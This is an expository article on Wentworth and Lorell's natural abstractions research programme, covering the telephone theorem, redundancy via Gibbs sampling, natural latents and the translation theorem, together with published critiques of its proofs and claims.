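# Natural abstractions: finding the high-level variables of a system through clusters and redundancy

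## What does it mean to summarise a system by high-level variables?

A natural abstraction is a summary of a complicated system that a wide range of observers, whether people, animals or machines, would learn to use. Temperature is the standard example. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, yet a physicist can predict the pressure from the temperature, the volume and the number of particles. The positions and velocities are low-level variables, which describe the gas in detail, and temperature is one of the few high-level variables that summarise them.

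John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), began publishing on such summaries in late 2019, and David Lorell later joined the work. They ask which summaries any capable observer would arrive at and which only reflect one observer's habits. They use information theory to argue that the high-level variables worth having carry information repeated in many parts of the system.

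### A chip, described three times

Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 exposition and critique of the programme, use the example of a computer running a program. At a very low level, electrons move through the metal and silicon of its chips, and nobody can work with a description that follows each one. Even Maxwell's equations, which govern the electric and magnetic fields around the electrons, require advanced mathematics. Engineers therefore replace these equations with a network of separate components, as Berggren (2023) explains in *Lumped-Element Abstraction*, and track the voltage at various points. This simpler description omits the position and speed of every electron, but it predicts most of what the computer will do almost as well as the full description would, with vastly fewer variables.

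The next step, from voltages to logic, also discards most of the information in the voltage. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an undergraduate course text, explains why engineers want this. Suppose a circuit stored a shade of grey as a voltage between 0 and 1 V. Every component adds a small error, so an input of V comes out as V + ε. Because V + ε is also a valid voltage, representing a slightly different grey, no later component can detect the error, so errors accumulate and the picture blurs.

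Digital circuits avoid this by recognising only two values. A voltage at or below a lower threshold counts as 0, and one at or above an upper threshold counts as 1. Voltages in between fall in a forbidden zone, where designers don't guarantee the circuit's behaviour. *What is Abstraction?*, Wentworth's first post on the subject, treats 0.01 V and 0.02 V as both zero. Designers also set tighter limits on each component's output than on its input, so a little noise on the wire between two components does no harm.

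After this step, a component with three inputs needs only a table of eight rows, one for each combination of 0s and 1s, and an upper limit on how long the output takes to settle. The table predicts the output, with occasional errors due to noise, but not the exact voltage on any wire or how warm the chip will run. Someone who types "4+3" and wants to know what will appear on the screen can ignore the 0s and 1s too and think only of numbers. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth points out that a few microns from the arithmetic unit, its exact voltages matter only for the numbers they carry.

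The chip is too easy a case in one respect, because engineers built it so that the summary would work. The gas also has a good summary, even though nobody designed it.

### Summaries and the questions they answer

A definition of abstraction has to say what the summary is for, because discarding information at random would lose crucial details and keep useless ones. Wentworth's first definition, in *What is Abstraction?*, was to keep exactly the information in a detailed model that is relevant to a chosen set of queries. For a street map of New York, the queries are about routes and distances, so the map omits potholes and building facades.

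Wentworth saw that this definition is too broad. For any summary, one can choose the queries it happens to answer, and then anything is an abstraction of anything. Wentworth therefore looked for large sets of queries that all need roughly the same information, and called the summaries that answer them natural abstractions. For example, the answers to many questions about a gas depend on the same three numbers. This is a fact about gases and doesn't depend on how we choose the questions.

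A reader of the post objected that usefulness still depends on what one wants. For example, an agent that cares only whether the MD5 hash of a DNA string (a scrambled number that a standard algorithm computes from the string) is prime needs a concept that nobody else can use. Another participant agreed but thought this mattered less than it seems, because writing DNA as a string made from four letters serves a very wide range of goals, while sorting it by hash serves very few. Neither said how wide the range must be before a summary counts as natural.

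### Counting in bits

To compare summaries, Wentworth and Lorell need a way of measuring what each one keeps, and a toy version of the chip is enough to introduce it. Suppose a wire sits at 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 or 0.99 V, each a quarter of the time. Its voltage V₁ is a random variable, a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. The entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about it:

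H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A wire's voltage with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. The wire's logical value B, which is 0 for the two lower voltages and 1 for the two upper ones, has an entropy of 1 bit.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. The voltage determines the logical value, so H(B|V₁) = 0. But H(V₁|B) = 1, because a wire that carries a 1 may be at 0.98 or 0.99 V. Converting the voltage to a logical value discards this one bit of information.

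Now let the circuit copy the logical value to a second, distant wire, whose voltage V₂ has the same four possible values and its own small, unrelated wobble. The two wires always agree on B, which leaves eight equally likely pairs of voltages and a joint entropy of 3 bits. Mutual information measures how many bits one variable tells about another, on average:

I(V₁;V₂) = H(V₁) + H(V₂) − H(V₁,V₂) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit

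The shared bit is B. Someone who knows B learns nothing more about one wire by measuring the other. The wires are therefore conditionally independent given B, which is written P(v₁,v₂|b) = P(v₁|b) P(v₂|b), or equivalently I(V₁;V₂|B) = 0. B accounts for everything the two wires have in common, and it can be determined from either wire alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent, and it is the central object of their theorems.

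"Latent" is short for latent variable, a quantity in a model that explains the observed ones and need not be observed itself. An engineer with a voltmeter reads V₁ and V₂ and posits B. Different people can posit different latents for the same data. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as independent rolls of one biased die, with the bias as the latent, while Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. Both assign the same probabilities to the numbers, but Bob's model need not contain anything that resembles a bias.

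Real variables rarely fit such conditions exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a size on the misfit between a true distribution P and a model Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

A model in which the two wires are unrelated gives each of the sixteen conceivable pairs a probability of 1/16, but eight of them occur with probability 1/8 and the others never occur. The error is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which equals the mutual information the model leaves out. A model in which both wires depend on B has no error. But suppose the wires share a power supply that nudges them up or down together, so that their small wobbles agree 90% of the time instead of half the time. Then B no longer accounts for everything the wires share, and even the model with B is off by 0.53 bits.

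Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, write such conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows run between variables. An arrow from B to V₁ and another from B to V₂ stand for the equation

P(b,v₁,v₂) = P(b) P(v₁|b) P(v₂|b)

Wentworth and Lorell start from a distribution and treat a Bayes net as a statement about it, which may be true, false, or true to within ε bits of KL divergence. Most people instead use a Bayes net to build a distribution, and often to assert what causes what. For Wentworth and Lorell, an arrow allows a dependence but doesn't require one, so a diagram with arrows between three variables also holds when all three are independent.

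The arrows in a Bayes net need not point from cause to effect. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* gives the example of a widget that passes through four steps on an assembly line, where a fault at one step can cause faults at the next. A chain of arrows from step 1 to step 4 correctly describes the resulting distribution, but so does a diagram that starts at step 3 and runs outwards in both directions, even though a fault at step 3 cannot cause one at step 2.

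The same notation can express the claim that X completely determines Y. Wentworth and Lorell draw X with an arrow to each of two copies of Y, which means the copies are independent given X. Since the copies are always equal, this holds only if X fully determines Y. Otherwise, given X = x, both copies equal y with probability P(y|x), while the diagram implies P(y|x)². The error is the average logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, which is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). For instance, if the copying circuit gets one value in a hundred wrong, the second wire determines the first wire's logical value to within 0.08 bits.

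These measures ignore how much computation it takes to get one thing from another, which Erik and colleagues consider a serious gap. Their example is a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message has the greatest possible mutual information with the original but is useless to anyone who wants to read it. Two observers could therefore have the same information, as measured in bits, and still be unable to translate each other's concepts.

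### Two hypotheses and the assumption behind them

All of this work assumes that large systems have small descriptions that predict well. Erik and colleagues regard some version of this as uncontroversial. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but because it is solid, six numbers specify its position and orientation. The lid adds a few more. In slides for a talk, Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth adds that such summaries must exist quite often, or science could not work the way it does.

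Beyond that assumption the programme makes two claims, which its readers have often run together and which Erik and colleagues separate.

The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Under this hypothesis, a large class of observers uses the same small portion of the world's information, though not every observer uses all of that portion. The abstractions in it are roughly discrete, so observers track a gear's speed of rotation or its temperature, but not some arbitrary weighted sum of the two, even though such sums form a continuous family. A sufficiently general observer can also learn any of these abstractions when it needs to, as a person who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples. The class of observers is still only vaguely defined. In 2023, Wentworth guessed that it consists of "distributed systems produced by local selection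 pressures", a description meant to cover both evolved brains and trained networks.

According to the redundant information hypothesis, these abstractions are functions of information that the system encodes many times. For example, one can estimate how fast a gear is spinning from any small patch of it, by averaging the velocities of the atoms in the patch and dividing by the distance to the axis. The velocity of a single atom is not encoded anywhere else. The hypothesis also includes the claim that most information is not repeated in this way, since otherwise it would rule out very little. Redundancy narrows the set of possible abstractions but does not pick out individual concepts, because nobody thinks the weighted sum of speed and temperature is a natural concept, even though it is also a function of redundant information.

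The universality and redundancy hypotheses could each be true without the other. Two neural networks might share a concept because they learned from the same captions, whether or not the concept tracks anything redundant in the world. Redundancy might also describe human concepts very well while a machine with other sensors and purposes relied on a different part of the redundant information. Comparing observers therefore tests universality but not redundancy, which has to be tested by examining the system they observe. Wentworth told Erik and colleagues that he was less sure of his particular mathematical definitions of redundancy than of most of the other claims.

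### Where the programme came from and what it is for

Wentworth came to abstraction through biology and finance. Biologists say that an E. coli bacterium gathers information about sugar in the water and uses it to reach more, but Wentworth told AXRP that their equations for the cell contain nothing that corresponds to a goal or a model of the world. He found a similar gap in the theory of financial markets. Defining an agent requires a boundary between it and its environment, which physics doesn't specify. That boundary is part of a high-level description, so Wentworth concluded that he first needed a theory of such descriptions.

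In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (April 2021), Wentworth announced a project to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. The theory was meant to make this algorithm possible. Two years later, Erik and colleagues noted that no major experiment had yet followed. The main work of 2023 and 2024 was on natural latents.

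One purpose of the programme is to say what human concepts refer to. People care about trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields, so stating precisely what somebody values requires an account of what "tree" refers to in a world of particles. The other purpose is to help interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A researcher who labels part of a network a tree detector has matched it to something outside the network, and Wentworth thinks the field lacks a mathematical account of what there is outside to match. Erik and colleagues share the goal but dispute Wentworth's view of the problem. They reply that researchers usually understand a network's inputs and can already test guesses about what its internal activity represents by tracing how the network transforms those inputs.

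Wentworth still had both purposes at the end of 2025. In *The Plan* (2025) he hopes to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI system's concepts reliably, find a suitable goal among them, and redirect the system's own search towards it. He describes natural latents there as a foothold, with much work left to do. They may indicate which variables belong in a high-level description, but they reveal little about the laws that connect those variables. For the chip, we would have the 0s and 1s but not the eight-row table that relates them.

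## Why would distant parts of a system share only a small summary?

Wentworth's first detailed theory was that a natural abstraction summarises the information that one part of a system contains about distant parts. Suppose the spinning gear is made of steel, has a radius of 5 cm and turns ten times a second. Its rim moves at about 3 m/s, while heat makes each iron atom jitter at about 200 m/s in any given direction, so you would learn almost nothing about the rotation by measuring one atom. But a cube of the steel a thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 85 billion atoms. Their jitters nearly cancel, so their average velocity matches the gear's local motion to within about a millimetre per second.

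Any such cube therefore reveals the gear's angular velocity, which in turn predicts the average velocity of every other cube, whereas one atom's jitter predicts nothing on the far side. If X stands for all the variables in one patch and Y for those in a distant patch, the theory claims that

P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X))

where f(X) is a summary much smaller than X. For the gear, f(X) would contain the angular velocity and perhaps a few other quantities, such as the temperature.

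### Locality, noise and chaos

Erik and colleagues set out the programme's three reasons for expecting distant parts of a system to share only a small summary. Physical influence is local, so information can reach a distant place only by passing through every layer in between. At each layer, noise from untracked variables destroys some of it. Chaos then magnifies small disturbances, so most information disappears over moderate distances. A mouse running from a cat can therefore ignore the movement of each hair on the cat, which will never affect the mouse in a way it could predict, but the cat's position and direction matter for much longer.

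A reader objected that starlight crosses many light years in what looks like a single hop. Wentworth replied that the light still passes through many layers of nearly empty space, and could have hit something in any of them. It seems like one hop because almost no information is lost in each layer.

Chaos also ended Wentworth's first attempt to compute abstractions. He had a working method for linear systems and hoped to treat more complicated ones as approximately linear within each small region. But a chaotic system moves far from its starting point before returning arbitrarily close to it. Wentworth reported in September 2021 that the behaviour inside a small region therefore doesn't show which information chaos will destroy.

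### The telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and small errors at each step add up until little of the original message is left. Suppose the message is a single bit and each player passes on the wrong value 1% of the time. The second player's version carries 0.92 bits of information about the original. After ten steps 0.56 bits remain, and after a hundred only 0.013.

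Wentworth generalised the game in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The messages M₀, M₁, M₂, … form a Markov chain, meaning that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In a physical system, each message is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the blanket's values, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Successive shells of air around a toaster form such a chain, and someone who measures the outermost shell can learn about the toaster only through the others. The blankets can also follow one another in time, as with snapshots of all the molecules in a box of gas.

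The theorem concerns sufficient statistics, which here are functions of Mₙ that keep everything Mₙ reveals about M₀. The conditional distribution P(M₀|Mₙ), which lists how probable each original message is given the one heard at step n, is a sufficient statistic. It is also minimal, because it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic.

The formal version of the theorem by Erik and colleagues covers any Markov chain of variables that are discrete or have a probability density. For any such chain, there are functions fₙ for which fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic at every step and converges in probability as n grows, meaning that the chance that it differs from its limit by more than any fixed amount falls to zero. We can take fₙ(Mₙ) to be P(M₀|Mₙ).

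The proof starts from the data processing inequality, a standard result that passing a message on can't add information about its source:

I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ)

Mutual information can never be negative. If it is finite at the start, it therefore falls towards some limit, and far enough along the chain it hardly falls at all. Because the messages form a Markov chain, the loss between step n and a later step n+k is

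I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ)

The right-hand side equals the average KL divergence of P(M₀|Mₙ₊ₖ) from P(M₀|Mₙ). When the loss is close to zero, these two distributions are nearly always close. The minimal sufficient statistics at all later steps therefore agree more and more closely, so they converge.

One reader's "uncharitable summary" was that the first half of the theorem is a tautology, since P(M₀|Mₙ) contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₀, and that the second half means only that information loss can't continue forever. The same reader pointed out that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed and moves the observer away from it. It doesn't show that someone beside the toaster can discard its details and still predict everything far away, which is closer to the result a theory of abstraction needs.

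### Exact and approximate constraints

Wentworth drew a stronger conclusion. Suppose Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀. Then P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) for every pair of messages that can occur together, so some function of one message always equals some function of the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. For instance, if every player in the game passes on a message as long as the one they heard, the length stays the same even when the words change. In the box of gas, collisions change the molecules' positions and velocities, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists use these quantities to describe a gas, which is the best evidence that the approach finds the right variables.

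In the September 2021 update, Wentworth summarized the theorem as "all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and added that only quantities exactly equal between two parts of the system can conserve it. Erik and colleagues object that the theorem is much narrower than this summary. Information can survive forever even if no exact constraint holds at any step.

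Wentworth's own post contains an example. Cut two pieces of string to match a first piece, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and throw the original away. Then cut two copies of each copy, discard the old ones, and repeat. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and together they are as good as one measurement of the original length with an error of

σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

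The error rises from 0.71σ after the first round towards σ, but never exceeds it. Some information about the first string is lost early on, and the average length carries the rest from one round to the next indefinitely. Each round shifts the average by less than the one before, but the probability that two successive averages are exactly equal is always zero.

The theorem guarantees that the summaries converge, but they can do so without the constraint holding exactly at any step, or even holding more and more often. Wentworth knew this and called it the "big loophole", but left it out of the September summary. The notation fₙ adds to the confusion because it suggests that the summary is a simple quantity, like an average or an energy. The theorem supplies only P(M₀|Mₙ), which may be as complicated as the system itself.

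### Redundant information

Relying on distance also caused a difficulty, because the theorem produces a summary for each sequence of blankets, and a large system has an enormous number of sequences running outwards from any point in any direction. In 2021 Wentworth listed as an open question whether all these summaries could be compressed into a single one. The second form of the theory, from 2022, replaces distance with redundancy.

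Start with values for all the variables in the system. Pick one variable, throw its value away and redraw it from its probability distribution given all the others. Do this over and over, choosing a different variable each time. The redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones:

I(X⁰;X^∞)

Here X⁰ stands for the original values of all the variables and X^∞ for their values after endless redrawing. If we discard and redraw the velocities in one patch of the gear, the other patches still determine the gear's overall rotation, so the redrawn patch turns with the rest. However, its atoms' original jitters are replaced by new ones.

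A coin toss and a written note of its result show how strict this test is. If the note is always right, we can keep redrawing the coin from the note and the note from the coin without ever losing the outcome. If the note is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of switching the value, and after a hundred redraws almost no information about the original toss remains.

Erik and colleagues point out that this procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. Early samples are biased towards the sampler's starting values, so statisticians want the sampler to lose all information about those values quickly. Wentworth is interested in the information that takes longest to disappear.

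In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, a Gibbs sampler eventually loses all information about its starting values, so strictly speaking there is no redundant information. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and n measurements of it, each with an error of about σ. One round of redrawing moves the average measurement by about σ/√n in a random direction, and T rounds move it by about σ√(T/n). With a million measurements, the drift takes around a million rounds to reach the error of a single measurement. The length is well conserved for a long time, but only an infinite number of measurements would conserve it forever. The result depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first, and Wentworth left that for mathematicians to settle.

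The definition is also too broad, because it counts information as redundant even if only two variables carry it. In a system that contains every variable twice, everything would be redundant. Erik and colleagues suggest redrawing several variables at once, which would keep only information that appears in many places. This requires choosing how many variables to redraw.

Redundancy gives a single summary for all directions. If we group the variables into non-overlapping layers that form a Markov chain, then according to the telephone theorem, the limiting summary can be computed from any one of the far-out layers. A single variable belongs to at most one layer, so when we redraw it, the other layers still determine the summary, and the new value has to agree with them. Redrawing therefore conserves the summary, so the summary is a function of the redundant information. This argument works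 for any choice of layers.

Erik and colleagues only sketch this argument and aren't sure it can be turned into a proof. The sketch treats the limiting summary as if each layer determined it exactly, and it assumes that endless redrawing converges to something well defined. Wentworth raised another doubt in *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022). In the ideal limit, the information that survives redrawing is the same as the information that travels far, but it isn't clear that they still match when both are approximate.

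### Is the summary small?

Nothing so far shows that the summary is small. If every player in the telephone game repeats the whole message perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary is the entire message. Wentworth had nevertheless written that it was "now basically proven" that most physical systems can be summarized far away with many fewer dimensions than the system has, though he admitted that he hadn't yet dealt with dimension. Erik and colleagues replied that dimension was the whole point of the claim. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. His experience with physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied few dimensions, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general.

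The case for small summaries therefore rests on examples. Wentworth's slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* list the singular values of a covariance matrix. Each value measures how strongly two sets of variables vary together along one independent direction. The values begin at 598,000, 121 and 0.19 and keep falling, so nearly all the shared variation lies along one direction. This is what a small summary would look like, though covariance captures only linear relationships.

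Wentworth also hoped to show that, given the summary, the low-level variables follow a simple kind of distribution. This matters for computation because a table of joint probabilities for twenty patches of wood in a chair, each with ten possible states, would have 10²⁰ entries.

He started from the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution can replace a million independent measurements with two numbers, the sample mean and the sample variance, and lose nothing relevant. The theorem states that a summary of fixed size exists, however many measurements there are, only for distributions in the exponential family:

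P(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) exp(f(θ)·Σ g(xᵢ)) Π h(xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters, Σ g(xᵢ) is the summary, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the normal distribution, g(x) = (x, x²). A reader of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* pointed out that the range of possible values must not depend on θ. For example, when numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest is a complete summary, although the distribution isn't in the exponential family.

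In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), Wentworth extended the theorem to variables that influence one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If D numbers summarise all the information about θ in the variables, then all but a few variables must follow the exponential form. The number of exceptions is less than k²D, where k is the largest number of variables in any variable's Markov blanket. In a network wired like a circuit of simple logic gates, k is 6, so with a three-number summary, fewer than 108 variables out of a million could be exceptions.

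This theorem assumes a small summary and derives the form of the distribution, so it can't show that small summaries exist. Wentworth wanted to apply it with the natural abstraction in place of θ. Statistical mechanics already describes gases this way. At temperature T, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is now Boltzmann's constant. If other abstractions worked similarly, a program could store a few functions like E and a weight for each, instead of an enormous table of probabilities.

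*Maxent and Abstractions* offers two partial arguments for this, one of which John Wentworth had checked numerically on small systems. In late 2022 Wentworth reported "a satisfying proof", but by the following March he had told Erik and colleagues that the proof was wrong and that he thought the whole statement was 80% likely to be false. The mistake was in a step meant to show that, given the redundant information, each variable still interacts directly with only a few others. The generalised theorem still stands, because Erik and colleagues proved it formally under some technical conditions, but its relevance to abstraction is now unclear.

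### Ordinary distances

Erik and colleagues' objection about infinite limits is more fundamental, because it would apply even if every proof were complete. The gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy, noise has erased all information about the rotation, just as it has for the jitter of the atoms. A theory about the infinite limit therefore leaves out the rotation, which is the abstraction it was meant to explain.

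A reader of Wentworth's original post suggested asking how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, instead of whether it travels forever. In the telephone game, for example, suppose the message has two bits, and each player gets the first wrong 10% of the time and the second only 0.01% of the time. After twenty steps the first bit is practically gone, and the total information about the original message has fallen from 2 bits to 0.98. Over the next 180 steps it falls only to 0.86. On this plateau the second bit is a good summary of the message, although it too will eventually disappear. The theorems don't address whether real systems have such plateaus or lose information smoothly at every scale.

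Wentworth agreed with the objection. He said he had kept his proofs informal partly because finite approximations were clearly the right approach and he didn't yet know how to handle them. He later admitted that the step was harder than he had expected.

His next attempt, *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), to which Lorell contributed, is exact at finite distances. It considers a Gibbs sampler that runs for T steps on a network of variables, starting from values X⁰ drawn from the system's own distribution. At each step the sampler redraws some variables using only their immediate neighbours, so an influence can spread by at most one link. Groups of variables at least 2T links apart therefore have no influence in common except X⁰, and are independent given X⁰.

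A commenter found the theorem obvious and doubted that it had much to do with abstraction, since it only rules out information that could never have mattered. Wentworth agreed that it was obvious once stated, but replied that it was useful for the next step, which is to notice that the sampler discards much of X⁰ along the way, so a summary needs to keep only what is left. Without that step, X⁰ is not a summary, because it contains as many variables as the system it is supposed to explain. How to approximate what is left, and how to represent it efficiently, remained open. Natural latents, which replaced these definitions, need neither a measure of distance nor an infinite limit.

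## When will two observers be guaranteed to share a high-level variable?

Two people can make identical predictions about everything they observe and still explain it with different unobserved quantities, called latents. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and Wentworth and Lorell take it up in their September 2025 paper. Their observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every possible observation. The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and each observer explains the connection between the parts with a latent, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can in principle work out Alice's.

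This can fail for the two wires on the chip, whose voltages share only the logical value B. Alice could use the first wire's voltage, V₁, as her latent, because once she knows it, nothing else about the first wire helps her predict the second. Bob could use V₂ for the same reason. They make the same predictions, but Bob still lacks one bit of V₁, because V₂ carries no information about the wobble on the first wire. If Alice had used B instead, Bob could have determined it from V₂.

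### Mediation and redundancy

B is safe because it is a natural latent, meaning it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ, so that I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. When this holds only roughly, I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is the mediation error.

A variable Λ′ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if we can work it out from either part alone. In other words, there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

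Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The redundancy errors are H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after we see one part. With more than two parts, a latent is natural if the parts are all independent given the latent and each part alone determines it.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Suppose Alice knows the volume and the number of molecules but not the temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two small, distant regions, each still containing a vast number of molecules. Alice can measure the temperature in either region, so it is redundant. It also mediates, because chaos has removed the other correlations between the regions, so once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other. Both conditions hold only approximately,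 since a finite region gives a very precise but imperfect estimate of the temperature.

A variable can easily satisfy one condition without the other, in which case it isn't a natural latent. Whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C is redundant, but it contains too little information to mediate, because even once we know the gas is above 50 °C, the two regions will still agree on whether it is at 60 °C or 90 °C. A complete list of the positions and velocities in the first region does mediate, but it contains too much information to be redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second region.

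### A mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between some parts and Λ′ is redundant over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same mathematics, compares the mediator to a pipe that is the only connection between two parts, X₁ and X₂, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

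The exact proof takes a few lines. Fix a value λ of the mediator. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these are the same variable, Λ′, which must therefore be independent of itself. For any value v that Λ′ might take,

P(Λ′=v|λ) = P(f₁(X₁)=v and f₂(X₂)=v | λ) = P(Λ′=v|λ)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given λ, one value of Λ′ has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Λ therefore determines Λ′.

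In the approximate case, the theorem becomes a bound on how uncertain Λ′ can be when we know Λ:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

To prove it, first split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(X₁;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because learning Λ as well can't increase the average uncertainty. This leaves I(X₁;Λ′|Λ). The chain rule for mutual information states that what two variables jointly reveal about X₁ equals what one of them reveals plus what the other then adds. Applying the rule to X₂ and Λ′ in both orders gives

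I(X₁;Λ′|Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ,Λ′) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(X₁;Λ′|Λ,X₂)

The second term on the left can't be negative, so we can drop it and replace the equals sign with ≤. The last term on the right is at most H(Λ′|X₂), because nothing can reveal more about Λ′ than the uncertainty that remains once X₂ is known. Adding the terms gives the bound.

*stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a response to the 2025 paper, contains a short proof in this algebraic style. It adds that the same steps work for individual objects if we replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. Wentworth and Lorell's own proof uses Bayes nets. They start with the diagram in which Λ points to X₁ and X₂, and attach a copy of Λ′ to each of them. The first copy adds at most H(Λ′|X₁) to the diagram's error, and the second adds at most H(Λ′|X₂). They then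 erase X₁ and X₂. This leaves a diagram in which Λ points to two copies of Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

Two simple examples show that the bound can't be tightened in general. First, let X₁ and X₂ be two records of one coin toss, let Λ′ be the result, and let Λ be a constant. The mediation error is 1 bit, the redundancy errors are zero, and H(Λ′|Λ) is 1 bit. Second, keep Λ constant, but let X₁ and X₂ be separate tosses and Λ′ the result of the first. The mediation error is zero, the redundancy error for X₂ is 1 bit because the second toss gives no information about the first, and H(Λ′|Λ) is again 1 bit.

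If the conditional entropy H(Λ′|Λ) is ε bits, someone who knows Λ and always guesses the most likely value of Λ′ will be wrong with probability at most ε/2.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

If Λ is a natural latent, every other mediator determines it, because Λ is redundant. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator: any variable that fully explains the connection between the parts contains at least as much information. In the gas, a full history of all the molecules between the two regions would also explain why the regions are alike, so that history must determine the temperature.

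Because Λ also mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the largest one. We can use the temperature to compute anything we could learn from each region alone, such as whether the gas is above 50 °C.

If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each latent determines the other. The latents can differ only in how their values are labeled, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. When the mediation and redundancy conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors.

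### The translation theorem

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Alice's latent Λᴬ and Bob's latent Λᴮ each mediate between X₁ and X₂. Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

One direction follows at once from the previous theorem. If Λᴬ is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines Λᴬ.

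For the converse, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates between X₁ and X₂ because, once we know X₁, there is no uncertainty about X₁ left for X₂ to reduce. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. That makes it redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural. Alice had no such guarantee when she used V₁ for the wires, because Bob could use V₂.

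In the approximate version, the necessary and sufficient conditions differ by a factor of two. For Alice to have at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent given any exact mediator, each of her redundancy errors must be at most ε. But if both errors are at most ε, the theorem guarantees only that her uncertainty is at most 2ε bits.

Comparing the two latents requires a joint distribution over them, but neither observer's model contains the other's latent. In the exact case, this isn't a problem because Alice's latent is a function of X₁, and Bob's model already describes how X₁ relates to his own latent. In the approximate case, the bound holds for every joint distribution consistent with both models.

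The converse describes real observers less well than the other half of the theorem does, because it relies on a Bob who would explain why two regions of a gas resemble each other by listing every molecule in one of them, as a scientist wouldn't. Wentworth and Lorell claim that their conditions are necessary only if we put no further restrictions on Bob. If we knew that Bob's latents were simple, or that he learned them in a particular way, Alice might also be able to safely use some latents that aren't natural.

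The forward direction doesn't depend on any such oddity, and Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use it. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and one of its concepts is a natural latent over them. Any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains how the two parts are connected must contain enough information to recover the old concept. A scientist could therefore check in advance whether a concept is likely to survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

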